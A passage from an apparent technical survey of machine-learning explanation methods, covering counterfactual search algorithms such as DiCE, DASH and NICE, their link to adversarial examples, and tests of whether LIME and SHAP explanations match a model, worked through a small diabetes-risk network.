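Both points lie exactly on the boundary, where the risk is 0.5 and still counts as high. A valid counterfactual has to go slightly further, for example to a glucose of 0.59, where the risk is 0.49. Pal and colleagues required every method to pass the threshold by a margin of 0.0001. A search that aims at the boundary can stop on either side of it. Wachter and colleagues' explanations for a diabetes dataset had scores of 0.51 for a target of 0.5.

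The scaling matters as much as the type of distance. If glucose and BMI are both normally distributed, their MADs are equal and the L1 answer doesn't change. If BMI's MAD were more than 1.5 times that of glucose, the closest point would move to glucose of 1.0 and BMI of 0. BMI would then account for most of the change, even though the patient and the network would be the same.

### DiCE: several counterfactuals at once

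A patient who cannot act on one counterfactual might be able to act on another. Random restarts are a poor way to find several, because different starting points often lead to the same place. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced, searches for a whole set *c*₁ … *c*_k together and minimises

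(1/*k*) Σ hinge(*c*_i) + (λ₁/*k*) Σ dist(*c*_i, *x*) − λ₂ det(**K**)

with λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1.

The hinge term replaces the squared miss, which would encourage needlessly large changes by pulling the output all the way to 0 or 1. The hinge adds no penalty once the candidate is far enough inside the target class. For a patient who should become low-risk, it equals max(0, 1 + score), so it reaches zero only at a score of −1, which is a risk of 0.27. That is well past the boundary, and in the small network it requires average glucose or less. With DiCE's weights, the best single counterfactual therefore lowers this patient's glucose by 1.2, twice the reduction needed to cross the boundary.

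The determinant of the matrix **K** rewards diversity. Each entry of **K** is 1 / (1 + the distance between two of the counterfactuals), so identical counterfactuals have an entry of 1. For a pair at distance *D*, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + *D*)². The clinic's unstable software alternated between two counterfactuals, glucose of 0.5 with BMI unchanged and glucose of 0.9 with average BMI. Averaged over the two features, and leaving out the MAD scaling, they are 0.5 apart and their determinant is 0.56. Glucose of 0.5 and glucose of 0.55, both with BMI unchanged, would have a determinant of only 0.05. The patient would see the clinic's two counterfactuals together, instead of one on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

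The loss leaves out the number of changed features because a count has no useful gradient. Instead, DiCE reduces the number of changes after the search. It restores slightly changed numerical features to their original values, one at a time, as long as the counterfactual keeps its new class. For a categorical feature such as occupation, DiCE gives each level a number between 0 and 1, adds a penalty that makes the numbers sum to 1, and picks the level with the largest number at the end. Picking a single level can undo the class change.

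Users can limit the range of a feature, list the features that may change, or set a larger penalty for changing a particular feature. Without such limits, the results can be useless to the person concerned. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education whom a network predicted to earn under $50,000, one of DiCE's counterfactuals was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree.

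Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, whether they asked for one or ten. On their version of the COMPAS reoffending data, which has only one numerical feature, most of the ten counterfactuals found by random restarts were duplicates or invalid. In exchange for diversity, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original input than those of the simpler methods.

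The name "DiCE" now covers several algorithms, so a reported result is hard to interpret unless the variant is named. The original needs the model's gradients, but the experiments in *CounterFlowNet* (2026) use variants that search at random, with a genetic algorithm, or through a tree of training cases, and *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) describes DiCE as a gradient-free sampler. *DiCE-Extended* (Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz, 2025) adds a fourth term to the objective, meant to reward counterfactuals that survive small perturbations. Varying the term's weight from 0 to 1 changed the paper's robustness measure by only about 0.0003, so the term seems to have had little effect on the search.

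### Other places to search

Gradient descent can try any combination of values. Other methods restrict the search, follow a guide or examine the model's structure, so they have different requirements and fail in different ways.

| What the method searches | What it needs | When it gives no valid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any input, by gradient descent | The model's slopes | The descent stops short of the boundary, or rounding a category undoes the change |
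| Any input, by exact solver | Every weight of the model | Time runs out, or no answer exists |
| Inputs pulled towards a prototype | Predictions and training data; slopes make it faster | Small changes leave the output flat |
| Mixtures of the case and a real neighbour | Predictions and training data | The neighbour differs in a feature that must not change |
| The case with whole time series from another record | Class probabilities and training data | No suitable record exists in the target class |
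| The latent space of a generative model | A generative model of the data, and often slopes | The generated record stays in the original class |

An exact solver can prove that no closer counterfactual exists. The hidden units in the small network can be on or off in four patterns, and within each pattern the score is a linear formula. Solving one small problem per pattern and keeping the closest answer gives a guaranteed minimum. A network with eight layers of 64 units has 512 hidden units, which give far too many patterns to list. Solvers can rule out most patterns without checking each one, but the problem is NP-hard. With 60 seconds per case and L1 distance, the solvers that Pal and colleagues tested certified a minimum for 94.5% of cases on two-layer networks, 46.8% on four-layer networks and 31.5% on eight-layer networks. The solvers also proved that no permitted change would switch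 the class in four cases, all applicants or defendants, which a heuristic search could not have proved by failing to find a counterfactual.

Pal and colleagues' method, DASH, gives up the proof for speed. It uses the slopes at a candidate to estimate the distance to the boundary, tries shorter and longer steps, keeps the 16 most promising failed candidates for the next round, and then moves the best answer back towards the original. For the small network's patient, the first estimate is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6, which is exact because the slopes stay constant along the way. In 9,000 searches on networks of up to 32 layers, DASH returned a valid counterfactual 99.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Wachter's method and 94.5% for DiCE. Pal and colleagues implemented all three methods themselves.

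Gradient-based search doesn't work on random forests and other tree ensembles, because their output is constant except where it jumps. Exact solvers can still find counterfactuals for them, since the search reduces to choosing a consistent set of branches through the trees, as *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) explains. Evolutionary methods can also work without gradients. One of them, MOC, optimizes candidates for closeness to the original, few changes, target probability and resemblance to the data. It returns a set in which no candidate beats another on every criterion, so the user has to choose one. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) uses the candidate closest to the original.

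### Prototypes and real neighbours

Van Looveren and Klaise, in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019), added a term to the loss that pulls the candidate towards a prototype of the target class, meaning a case that represents that class. This speeds up the search and should lead it to more ordinary cases, but it doesn't by itself prevent impossible values for categories. *Explainable AI meets Healthcare* (2020) applied the method to a heart-disease table. For one patient, it reported a counterfactual with a resting blood pressure 20 points lower, a maximum heart rate 8 beats higher and a chest-pain type lower by 0.81. Chest-pain type is a code for a category, so a fractional change matches no real type, like the fractional race in the law-school example.

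Other methods start from a real person's record. The simplest, used by Google's What-If Tool, returns the nearest training case with a different prediction. It always finds an answer if such a case exists, and the answer is realistic, but it tends to be far from the original case, and showing it reveals a real person's data.

To build a counterfactual, *NICE* (Brughmans and Martens, 2021) finds the nearest training case that belongs to the target class and that the model classifies correctly. It then copies that case's values into the original case, one feature at a time. At each step it tries every remaining feature and keeps the swap with the highest reward. In the version for sparse explanations, this is the swap that moves the prediction furthest. NICE stops when the predicted class changes.

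Suppose the neighbour of the small network's patient has glucose of 0.3 and BMI of 0.1. Copying the BMI leaves a score of 0.8, while copying the glucose gives −0.7, so NICE copies the glucose and stops. The result changes only one feature, but by more than necessary, because NICE can use only the neighbour's value and a glucose of 0.59 would have sufficed. If the neighbour instead has glucose of 0.9 and BMI of −0.2, neither swap is enough on its own, so NICE makes both and returns the neighbour herself. NICE always has an answer because, in the worst case, it returns a real person whose class is already known.

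Brughmans and Martens compared methods on ten datasets, with one neural network and one random forest for each. NICE found a counterfactual for every case. The prototype method found one for 97.2% of cases with the neural networks and 73.5% with the forests, where it took nearly four minutes per case on average. All methods could use only the models' predictions, and the prototype method would have been faster on the networks if it could also have used their slopes. SEDC, which replaces values with the column's average or most common value, found a counterfactual for 76.3% of cases with the networks and 69.0% with the forests. It always succeeds when the target is the class the model predicts for the all-average case. In the small network that class is low risk, so SEDC would find a counterfactual for every high-risk patient but not for every low-risk one.

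NICE is no longer guaranteed to find a valid counterfactual when some features must stay fixed, because the neighbour may differ from the input in exactly those features. With such constraints, NICE returned a valid counterfactual in 98.9% of Pal and colleagues' searches.

### Values borrowed from another patient's record

Hospital data often come as time series, such as hourly readings of heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen. Changing single readings can create a curve that no patient would produce. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (Ates, Aksar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method, now known as CoMTE, that avoids this by swapping whole series. For example, it could replace a patient's entire heart-rate curve with that of another patient whom the model classifies as low-risk.

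CoMTE picks as donors several of the nearest training records that the model correctly assigns to the target class. For each donor, it tries swapping in each series, keeps the swap that raises the target probability most, and repeats until that probability reaches 0.95. A faster version starts from a random set of swaps and improves it step by step. Its loss adds no penalty for up to three swapped series, a number that Ates and colleagues took from earlier work on how many features an explanation should have.

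All the swaps in one explanation come from a single donor. As in NICE, this guarantees a change of class, because swapping everything yields the donor. The target probability may still fall short: if the model gives the donor a target probability of 0.7, the search may never reach 0.95.

Ates and colleagues argue that borrowed series are realistic because someone measured them. That is true of each curve separately, but no body might produce one patient's heart rate together with another's blood pressure. They tested the method on supercomputer telemetry and motion recordings, so their results are not direct evidence about patients. Native Guide, a related method, replaces only a stretch of a series. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) notes that Native Guide fails when the data contain no suitable neighbour.

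### Searching a latent space

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses a record into a few numbers and one that rebuilds the record from them. The possible values of those numbers form its latent space. A search for a counterfactual can move through this space, rebuilding a record at each step and running the classifier on it. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) describes two such methods for time series, LatentCF++ and Glacier.

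Suppose that BMI tends to be half of glucose in the training data, and that an autoencoder has reduced each patient to a single number *t*, which it decodes as glucose *t* and BMI *t*/2. The patient with glucose of 1.2 and BMI of 0.6 has *t* = 1.2. Her score along this line is 4*t* − 3, so she reaches the boundary at *t* = 0.75, with glucose of 0.75 and BMI of 0.375. Both features fall together, as they do among real people. The autoencoder cannot represent a lean patient with glucose of 1.2 and BMI of −0.5, so it changes her record before the search begins, and part of the change presented as an explanation is reconstruction error.

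The numbers in a latent space usually have no meaning of their own, so it is hard to forbid a particular change there. The search also requires a trained generative model. In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained theirs to keep the classes apart in the latent space and started each search from a prototype. They report 18.7% better plausibility than earlier methods on radar recordings of gestures and on handwritten letters.

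### The same search produces adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Attackers look for the smallest change that switches the class, which is the same problem as finding a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues called the result of one well-known attack "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their results can be.

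Images yield invisible changes and tables usually don't, largely because images have many more features. Suppose a score has to fall by 1.8 and every feature has a slope of 1. The smallest Euclidean change moves each feature by 0.9 if there are two features, but by only 0.0023 if the features are the 784 pixels of a small image. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, adds that real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. A nearby point in another class is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable there.

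Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation* (2020), hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ in whether the features mean something to the person who receives the explanation, as "income" does and pixel 412 doesn't. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, distinguishes them by their aims. An attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while an explanation should change few features, resemble real data and describe something a person could do.

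The experiments by Pal and colleagues suggest that these aims matter mainly through the limits built into the search. Two attack algorithms that ran without limits on permitted changes switched the class in at least 90% of cases on every table, but on three of the four tables, at most 30% of their answers were valid once the limits were applied. A third attack, which was given the limits on each feature's range and direction, produced valid answers 93.6% of the time.

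Freiesleben thinks aims depend too much on the user to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals. He instead uses the true label, requiring an adversarial example, but not a counterfactual, to be misclassified. If an image classifier is always right, a search that starts from a picture of a 3 can still return a similar picture of a 9, which is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples. He adds a smaller difference, that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example can be further away. Closeness matters because a loan applicant whose counterfactual needlessly changes her gender will wrongly take her gender for a cause. Much of what counterfactual software returns is not as close as possible, so it would not count as a counterfactual by this standard.

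The argument about the perfect classifier shows that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different concepts, but it is harder to apply to a particular output. The small network gives low risk to an invented patient with glucose of 0.59 and BMI of 0.6. She is an adversarial example if real patients with those values mostly fall ill, and an ordinary counterfactual if they mostly stay well. The network's output is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires data on what happened to similar patients. Either answer is informative for a developer, since a misclassified counterfactual reveals a fault in the model.

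## Checking whether a LIME explanation matches the model

LIME's default explanation of the small network's prediction for the patient gives glucose a coefficient of 0.43 and BMI a coefficient of −0.01. Anyone who has the network's formula can see that the BMI coefficient is misleading. A large network has no readable formula, so people have to test the explanation against the network's outputs. The tests range from reusing predictions that LIME has already collected, which takes the least compute, to training new models, which takes the most.

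### Local fidelity

The usual measure of local fidelity is a weighted R²:

R² = 1 − Σ π (*f* − *g*)² / Σ π (*f* − *f̄*)²

The sums run over the made-up rows. As before, *f* is the classifier's prediction, *g* the surrogate's and π the row's weight, and *f̄* is the weighted average of the classifier's predictions. The numerator is the loss that LIME minimises, and the denominator is the loss of a surrogate that predicts *f̄* for every row. A perfect surrogate therefore scores 1, and one that does no better than this constant scores 0. The LIME package computes this number on its own 5,000 rows and stores it with each explanation as `score`.

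In the earlier example with two bins per feature, the classifier's average predictions were 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, and the surrogate was off by 0.075 in each of the four groups. With equal weights, the numerator is 4 × 0.075² = 0.0225 and the denominator is 0.3875, so R² is 0.94. Despite this high R², the surrogate predicts 0.825 for the patient's group, where the model averages 0.90, and it understates how much BMI matters for her. R² would usually be lower if it were calculated from individual predictions instead of group averages, because predictions usually vary within a group and the surrogate cannot capture that variation.

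A surrogate can have a high R² without fitting the network well near the patient. For the small network, LIME's surrogate has an R² of about 0.77 against the 16 quartile averages with the default weights. But it predicts 0.75 for everyone in the patient's two bins, while the network's predicted risk there ranges from 0.42 to nearly 1. Since the surrogate's prediction is constant, its R² on fresh rows drawn from those bins cannot be above 0. The score of 0.77 comes almost entirely from people who don't resemble her, because the wide kernel gives them nearly as much weight as her neighbours.

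The remedy is to draw new rows close to the patient and compute the fit on them. Shrestha and colleagues did this for their hinge-based variant, HF-LIME, using 50,000 new points around each case. They reported root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in units of probability, so an RMSE of 0.1 means that the surrogate is typically off by about 10 percentage points. RMSE can also mislead. In a cloud of points around the small network's patient, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each feature, a surrogate that predicted 0.86 for every point would have an RMSE of only 0.04 and an R² of about 0, and it would not show how either feature affects the prediction. Where the classifier is nearly flat, R² can be low even though the surrogate is never far off, so it makes sense to report both measures.

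HF-LIME's RMSE was on average 65% lower than LIME's. It was 32% lower than that of LEMON, a 2023 method that samples the same way HF-LIME does but keeps a linear surrogate. LEMON's RMSE was 47% lower than LIME's, so much of the improvement came from the sampling. The test also puts LIME at a disadvantage, because the test points came from the distribution on which HF-LIME and LEMON train, while LIME trains on a different one.

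For neural networks, the hinges often added little. At LIME's default kernel width, HF-LIME's error on the diabetes data was 0.139 and LEMON's was 0.145, while on the breast cancer data HF-LIME's was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228. LIME's error on the breast cancer data was 0.985. Always predicting 0.5 would have given a lower error, since that prediction can never be off by more than 0.5.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested explanations of a network with four hidden layers. They measured R² without the weights, so distant rows counted as much as nearby ones. Linear LIME scored between 0.24 and 0.55 on six of the eight datasets, so the formula behind its bar chart missed about half or more of the variation in the network's output. It scored above 0.86 on the other two. Their neural decision tree scored between 0.52 and 0.96. It scored lower than linear LIME only on the Ames housing data, with 0.71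 against linear LIME's 0.87.

A very high score can be a warning sign when the surrogate is flexible. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene report that decision-tree surrogates reached an R² of about 1.000, while the usual linear surrogate fell as low as 0.047. They computed R² on perturbed samples of the kind LIME fits to. A tree with enough branches can memorise its samples, so the perfect scores might be lower on new ones.

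### Following the explanation as a recipe

Readers often take an explanation as advice about what would change the result. Testing this takes one more query: make the change and see what the classifier predicts. In 2021, *To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced LEAF, a software framework that turns the idea into a score called prescriptivity. For a threshold of 0.5, LEAF finds the point *x*′ nearest to the patient at which the surrogate gives exactly 0.5, and computes

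prescriptivity = max(0, 1 − 2 |*f*(*x*′) − 0.5|)

The best linear approximation to the small network's score at the patient is its tangent plane, *z* = 1.8 + 3(*g* − 1.2) + 2(*b* − 0.6), where *g* is glucose and *b* is BMI. The nearest point to the patient where the plane reaches 0 is the Euclidean counterfactual from the previous section. That point lies exactly on the network's boundary, so the plane's prescriptivity is 1, the maximum.

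If she wants to change only her weight, a BMI of −0.3 would be enough according to the same plane, but the network still gives her a risk of 0.55 there, the lowest she can reach without lowering her glucose. LEAF's formula would give this failed change a score of 0.90, since 0.55 is close to 0.5. A change that brought her risk down to 0.2 would work but score only 0.4. LEAF penalises overshooting by design, because it measures how accurately the surrogate locates the boundary. Anyone checking advice should also record whether the class changed, and should test the changes a reader is likely to make as well as the shortest one.

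Default LIME has different errors. Its surrogate's prediction falls from 0.75 to 0.32 as soon as the patient's glucose drops below 0.67, the start of the top quartile, but the network's risk is still 0.54 at a glucose of 0.66. LIME's slope for BMI is also wrong, yet it correctly implies that losing weight alone won't help her. The other explanation has the right slope for BMI but wrongly implies that losing weight alone would help.

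In LEAF's experiments, too, the explanation with higher fidelity was not always more useful. For one person in a survey of drug use, a random forest gave a probability of 0.72 for frequent caffeine consumption. LIME's explanation had a local fidelity of 0.76, while the explanation from SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP, had 0.38. Yet changing the person's features as SHAP's explanation suggested led closer to the classifier's decision boundary than following LIME's. LEAF measures local fidelity by how often the surrogate and the classifier agree on the class of samples drawn around the case with LIME's sampling method. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* acknowledges that this measure favours LIME, which optimises something very similar.

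Both explanations in that example showed only four of the ten features. The SHAP values of those four added up to 0.67, not 0.72, so the guarantee that SHAP values sum to the prediction did not hold for the explanation shown. LEAF checks this with local concordance, which is 1 minus the gap between the classifier's output and the surrogate's for the case being explained, using only the displayed features. For the small network's patient, LIME gives 0.75 and the network 0.86, so local concordance is 0.89.

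On the drug survey, explanations of linear and logistic classifiers worked well as recipes for changing the prediction. Explanations of the neural network did not, whether they came from LIME or SHAP and however many features they included. One explanation of a network did work strikingly well on a different dataset, but it was a hand-picked case with high prescriptivity. The network predicted a heart risk of 0.81 for a fictional 49-year-old smoker, and changing three features, including lowering her systolic pressure from 235 to 125.5, reduced the prediction to 0.49.

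### Are the top features necessary or sufficient?

A recipe test needs a specific change, which a ranking of features doesn't supply. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, used counterfactual searches to fill the gap. To find out how necessary a feature's value is for the prediction, they let the search change only that feature:

necessity = valid, distinct counterfactuals found ÷ counterfactuals requested

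To find out whether the value is sufficient, they fixed it and let everything else change:

sufficiency = share found with all features free − share found with this feature fixed

For the small network's patient, with one counterfactual requested, glucose scores 1 on both measures because lowering it alone switches the class, and no change in BMI can do so while glucose is fixed. BMI scores 0 on both. These scores separate the two features much more sharply than the slopes of 3 and 2 do.

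Mothilal and Tan ran these tests on the top three features from LIME and SHAP, for 200 cases from each of three tabular datasets about income and credit. On the German credit data, which has 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Searches that could change only the features outside the top three almost always changed the prediction. Sufficiency was close to zero on two of the datasets, because the search could nearly always change the prediction without changing the fixed feature.

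The exception was a loan dataset dominated by one column, the lender's own grade for the loan. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases, and changing it alone was nearly always enough to get a single counterfactual. Even so, the grade's sufficiency was below 20%.

These results are a reason not to read "most important" as "decisive", but they are weaker evidence that the rankings are unfaithful. Necessity mostly fell from the first feature to the third, as it should if the order is right. The comparison is also uneven, since a search that can change 17 features has far more options than a search that can change only one. The scores also depend on the search method. The version of Wachter's method used in these experiments had trouble finding several distinct counterfactuals, and its failures made some features look more sufficient than they were.

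### Removing features

Removal tests check the ranking directly. The tester replaces the top-ranked feature with a neutral value such as the column's average, then the second, and so on, recording the prediction each time. If the ranking is right, the prediction should fall quickly. Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, a 2023 benchmark, write the "most relevant first" score as

MoRF = (1/(*L* + 1)) Σ (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the top *k* features replaced))

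where *k* runs from 0 to *L*. Removing the least relevant features first gives a second score, and subtracting it from MoRF gives the area between the two curves, or ABPC.

For the small network's patient, replacing glucose with its average lowers the risk from 0.858 to 0.269, and replacing BMI as well makes no further difference. MoRF is (0 + 0.589 + 0.589) / 3 = 0.393. Starting with BMI gives (0 + 0.212 + 0.589) / 3 = 0.267, so ABPC is 0.126. The tangent plane, Integrated Gradients and default LIME all rank glucose first, so they all get this score, even though the plane gives BMI two thirds of glucose's weight and LIME gives it almost none. A related metric, infidelity, tests the sizes of the weights by changing the input at random and comparing the change in output that the attribution implies with the change that occurs.

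Replacing values can create impossible patients, just as LIME's sampling can. If a two-year-old's age becomes 40 while her height stays at 85 cm, a large change in output may reflect the strangeness of the record more than the importance of age. The M4 results show how large this effect can be for images. On a standard image classifier, removing pixels in random order gave a MoRF of 0.599, and removing them in the order from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions, gave 0.628. Most of the drop came from damaging the picture, whichever pixels were removed first. ABPC largely cancels this out because both of the removal orders it compares damage the picture. It was 0.008 for the random order and 0.424 for Grad-CAM.

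Another way around the problem is to retrain the model without the feature. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes a version of this test, ROAR (remove and retrain), that compares the original model's output with the new model's. The new model was trained on such inputs, but it is a different model. Suppose a network relies on BMI and the table also has a column for waist size. The retrained network can use waist size instead and predict almost the same risk. The test would then suggest that BMI contributed little to the original prediction, even though that prediction depended on it.

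A test can also mislead when it is built in the same way as one of the explainers. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 tables. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and measures how much the prediction changes. One of the paper's tests, faithfulness estimate, also perturbs features, then correlates the resulting changes in the prediction with the attribution.

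Feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1.00, which Pereira and colleagues attributed to the method's similarity to the test. They grouped the models by predictive performance. For cases that every model classified correctly, the group averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for ablation, from 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. LIME's scores also varied the most.

On a second faithfulness test, which removes features in order of rank, the three methods scored almost the same, with 0.52, 0.53 and 0.52 in one typical group. LIME's poor result on the first test is therefore not enough to reject it. LIME also ran with 200 samples and a kernel width of 0.1, far from the standard package's defaults, and Pereira and colleagues suspect the kernel width hurt its result. They tested logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, but no neural networks. Across these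 models, better predictive performance did not reliably come with better explanations, so a classifier's explanations need testing even when its predictions are accurate.

### Models whose reasons are known

The most direct test is to explain a model whose important features are already known. "Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, did this with book and DVD reviews. Its logistic regressions and decision trees used at most ten words for any one review, and the test measured what share of those words each explanation found. LIME found more than 90% of them on average for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which greedily removed one word at a time, did badly on the trees because removing a single word often had no effect on their output.

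This is good evidence that LIME for text can find the features a simple model uses. It doesn't show whether LIME estimates the sizes of their effects correctly, and ten-word models are far simpler than the networks people want explained. LIME also works differently on tables, where it uses the binning procedure.

In a second simulation, LIME's inventors marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it, and a simulated user had to detect such predictions from their explanations. LIME beat the three other methods for every classifier. This result is less impressive because LIME for text learns from samples with words deleted, so the test again resembles the explainer.

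Testers can also build the network by hand, like the small one used here. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs handcrafted neural networks with synthetic data, so that each pair tests one type of behaviour against a known attribution. The tester still has to decide which attribution counts as correct. For the small network's patient, Integrated Gradients will fail a test that treats the slopes as correct, although both attributions are exact. With few enough features, a tester can also calculate exact Shapley values and compare KernelSHAP's estimates with them. This checks how accurate the estimates are, but not whether Shapley values are what the reader needs.

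### The metrics disagree with each other

With so many imperfect tests, it would be reassuring if they agreed. Li and colleagues applied five faithfulness metrics to images and text. Besides MoRF, ABPC and infidelity, they used a consensus score, which measures how closely the explanation of one model matches the average explanation of several models. For the fifth, on images, they painted patches onto training pictures and reversed those pictures' labels, so that a model had to use the patch to get them right. These are the results for one image classifier:

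| Method | MoRF (higher is better) | ABPC (higher) | Consensus (higher) | Infidelity (lower) | Planted patch (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of the input. Each method does best in at least one column. The methods score almost the same in the last column, which uses the planted patch, while random explanations score only 0.078. The planted patch can therefore expose very bad methods but doesn't help rank good ones.

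Across all the models and methods, ABPC and the consensus score had a correlation of 0.58. Consensus and infidelity had a correlation of −0.59, which also indicates agreement because lower infidelity is better. MoRF was almost uncorrelated with consensus and infidelity, and its correlation with ABPC was only 0.29, even though ABPC is partly calculated from MoRF.

Agreement with the consensus score is a doubtful measure of an explanation's quality, because it works only if well-trained models rely on similar features. If one hospital's network had learned to use patient ID numbers and the others hadn't, a faithful explanation of that network would show this and therefore score badly.

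M4 contains no tabular data, so its exact correlations may not hold there, but the two removal tests in Pereira and colleagues' study disagreed in a similar way. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that even changing the settings of an evaluation can change how the methods rank. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which deals with explanations of a model's uncertainty, advises against using faithfulness scores as the only criterion because the metrics themselves may not be trustworthy.

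### The explainers disagree too

Two explainers often give different explanations of the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Mothilal and Tan found this with a model that predicted hospital admission from over 200 features. LIME's most important features were the patients' chief complaints, SHAP's were demographic, and DiCE most often changed the triage measurements. An analyst's conclusion about whether the model relied on demographics would therefore have depended on which explainer she used.

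On smaller tables, averaging partly hid the disagreement. For the two tables with eight features, LIME's and SHAP's average importance scores were strongly correlated, but their rankings for individual people differed significantly on most features. On the German credit data, the features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were the two that DiCE changed most in 98% of cases.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. Mothilal and Tan give the example of a classifier that outputs yes when 0.45*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ is at least 0.5. If both features are 1, the total is 0.55. LIME and SHAP will rank *x*₁ well above *x*₂ because *x*₁ has the larger coefficient. But the total is close to the threshold, so reducing *x*₂ to 0.49 switches the class, and a counterfactual method may well report that change, which is also a correct explanation. Other disagreements come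 from too few samples or poorly chosen settings, and you can't tell which kind you have from the explanations alone.

Agreement among most explainers doesn't establish that an explanation matches the model, because methods that generate similar artificial data can make the same errors. Developers can also deliberately build a model that explainers based on perturbed inputs describe incorrectly.

### What some attributions cannot tell anyone

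Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that better estimation cannot fix part of the problem for a popular class of attribution methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on some baseline data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's number depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

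The question is whether someone who sees only the attribution can tell how the model behaves when one feature changes slightly. A simple case with one feature shows why this can be impossible. Take a patient with glucose of 1.2, a baseline of 0 and two models:

| Glucose | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

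Both models are straight lines between these points. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 1.2 minus the score at 0, which is 1.2 for both models. Yet a little more glucose raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature increases the output.

The general proof works the same way. It fixes whatever behaviour one likes near the patient, then bends the model further away until the attribution takes any desired value. Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as

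specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a user who relies on the attribution correctly recognises each of two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Both are measured on the models for which the user does worst. Tossing a coin already gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline data lies outside the small range in question, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent ones. This holds for ordinary neural networks but not for linear models, for which these attributions work.

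One objection to the second assumption is that the theorem concerns the worst model a network could represent, which training on real data may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of several datasets, then moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and observing how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

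*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes the theorem for relying on complex functions and giving no clear way forward. It presents its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for attributions to groups of features. The first criticism seems overstated, since the bent models need only a few straight pieces, as model B shows. The positive result is a real addition, but the explanation then reports attributions to groups rather than to single features.

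Defenders of SHAP could also say that its values were never meant to predict small changes. The values divide up the difference between this prediction and the average one, and the theorem doesn't show that they do this wrongly. That is a fair defence of the method, but not of how people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

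The theorem does not apply to LIME, but LIME can still miss how a model responds to a feature. Its default coefficients for tabular data reflect only averages over bins, so they would be the same whether the model's output rose or fell with BMI inside the patient's bins, as long as those averages did not change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. A question about one feature takes few queries. Running the small network on twenty copies of the patient, identical except for progressively lower BMIs, would be enough to show that the tangent plane is wrong about how losing weight would change the prediction.

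## Checking whether a counterfactual matches the model

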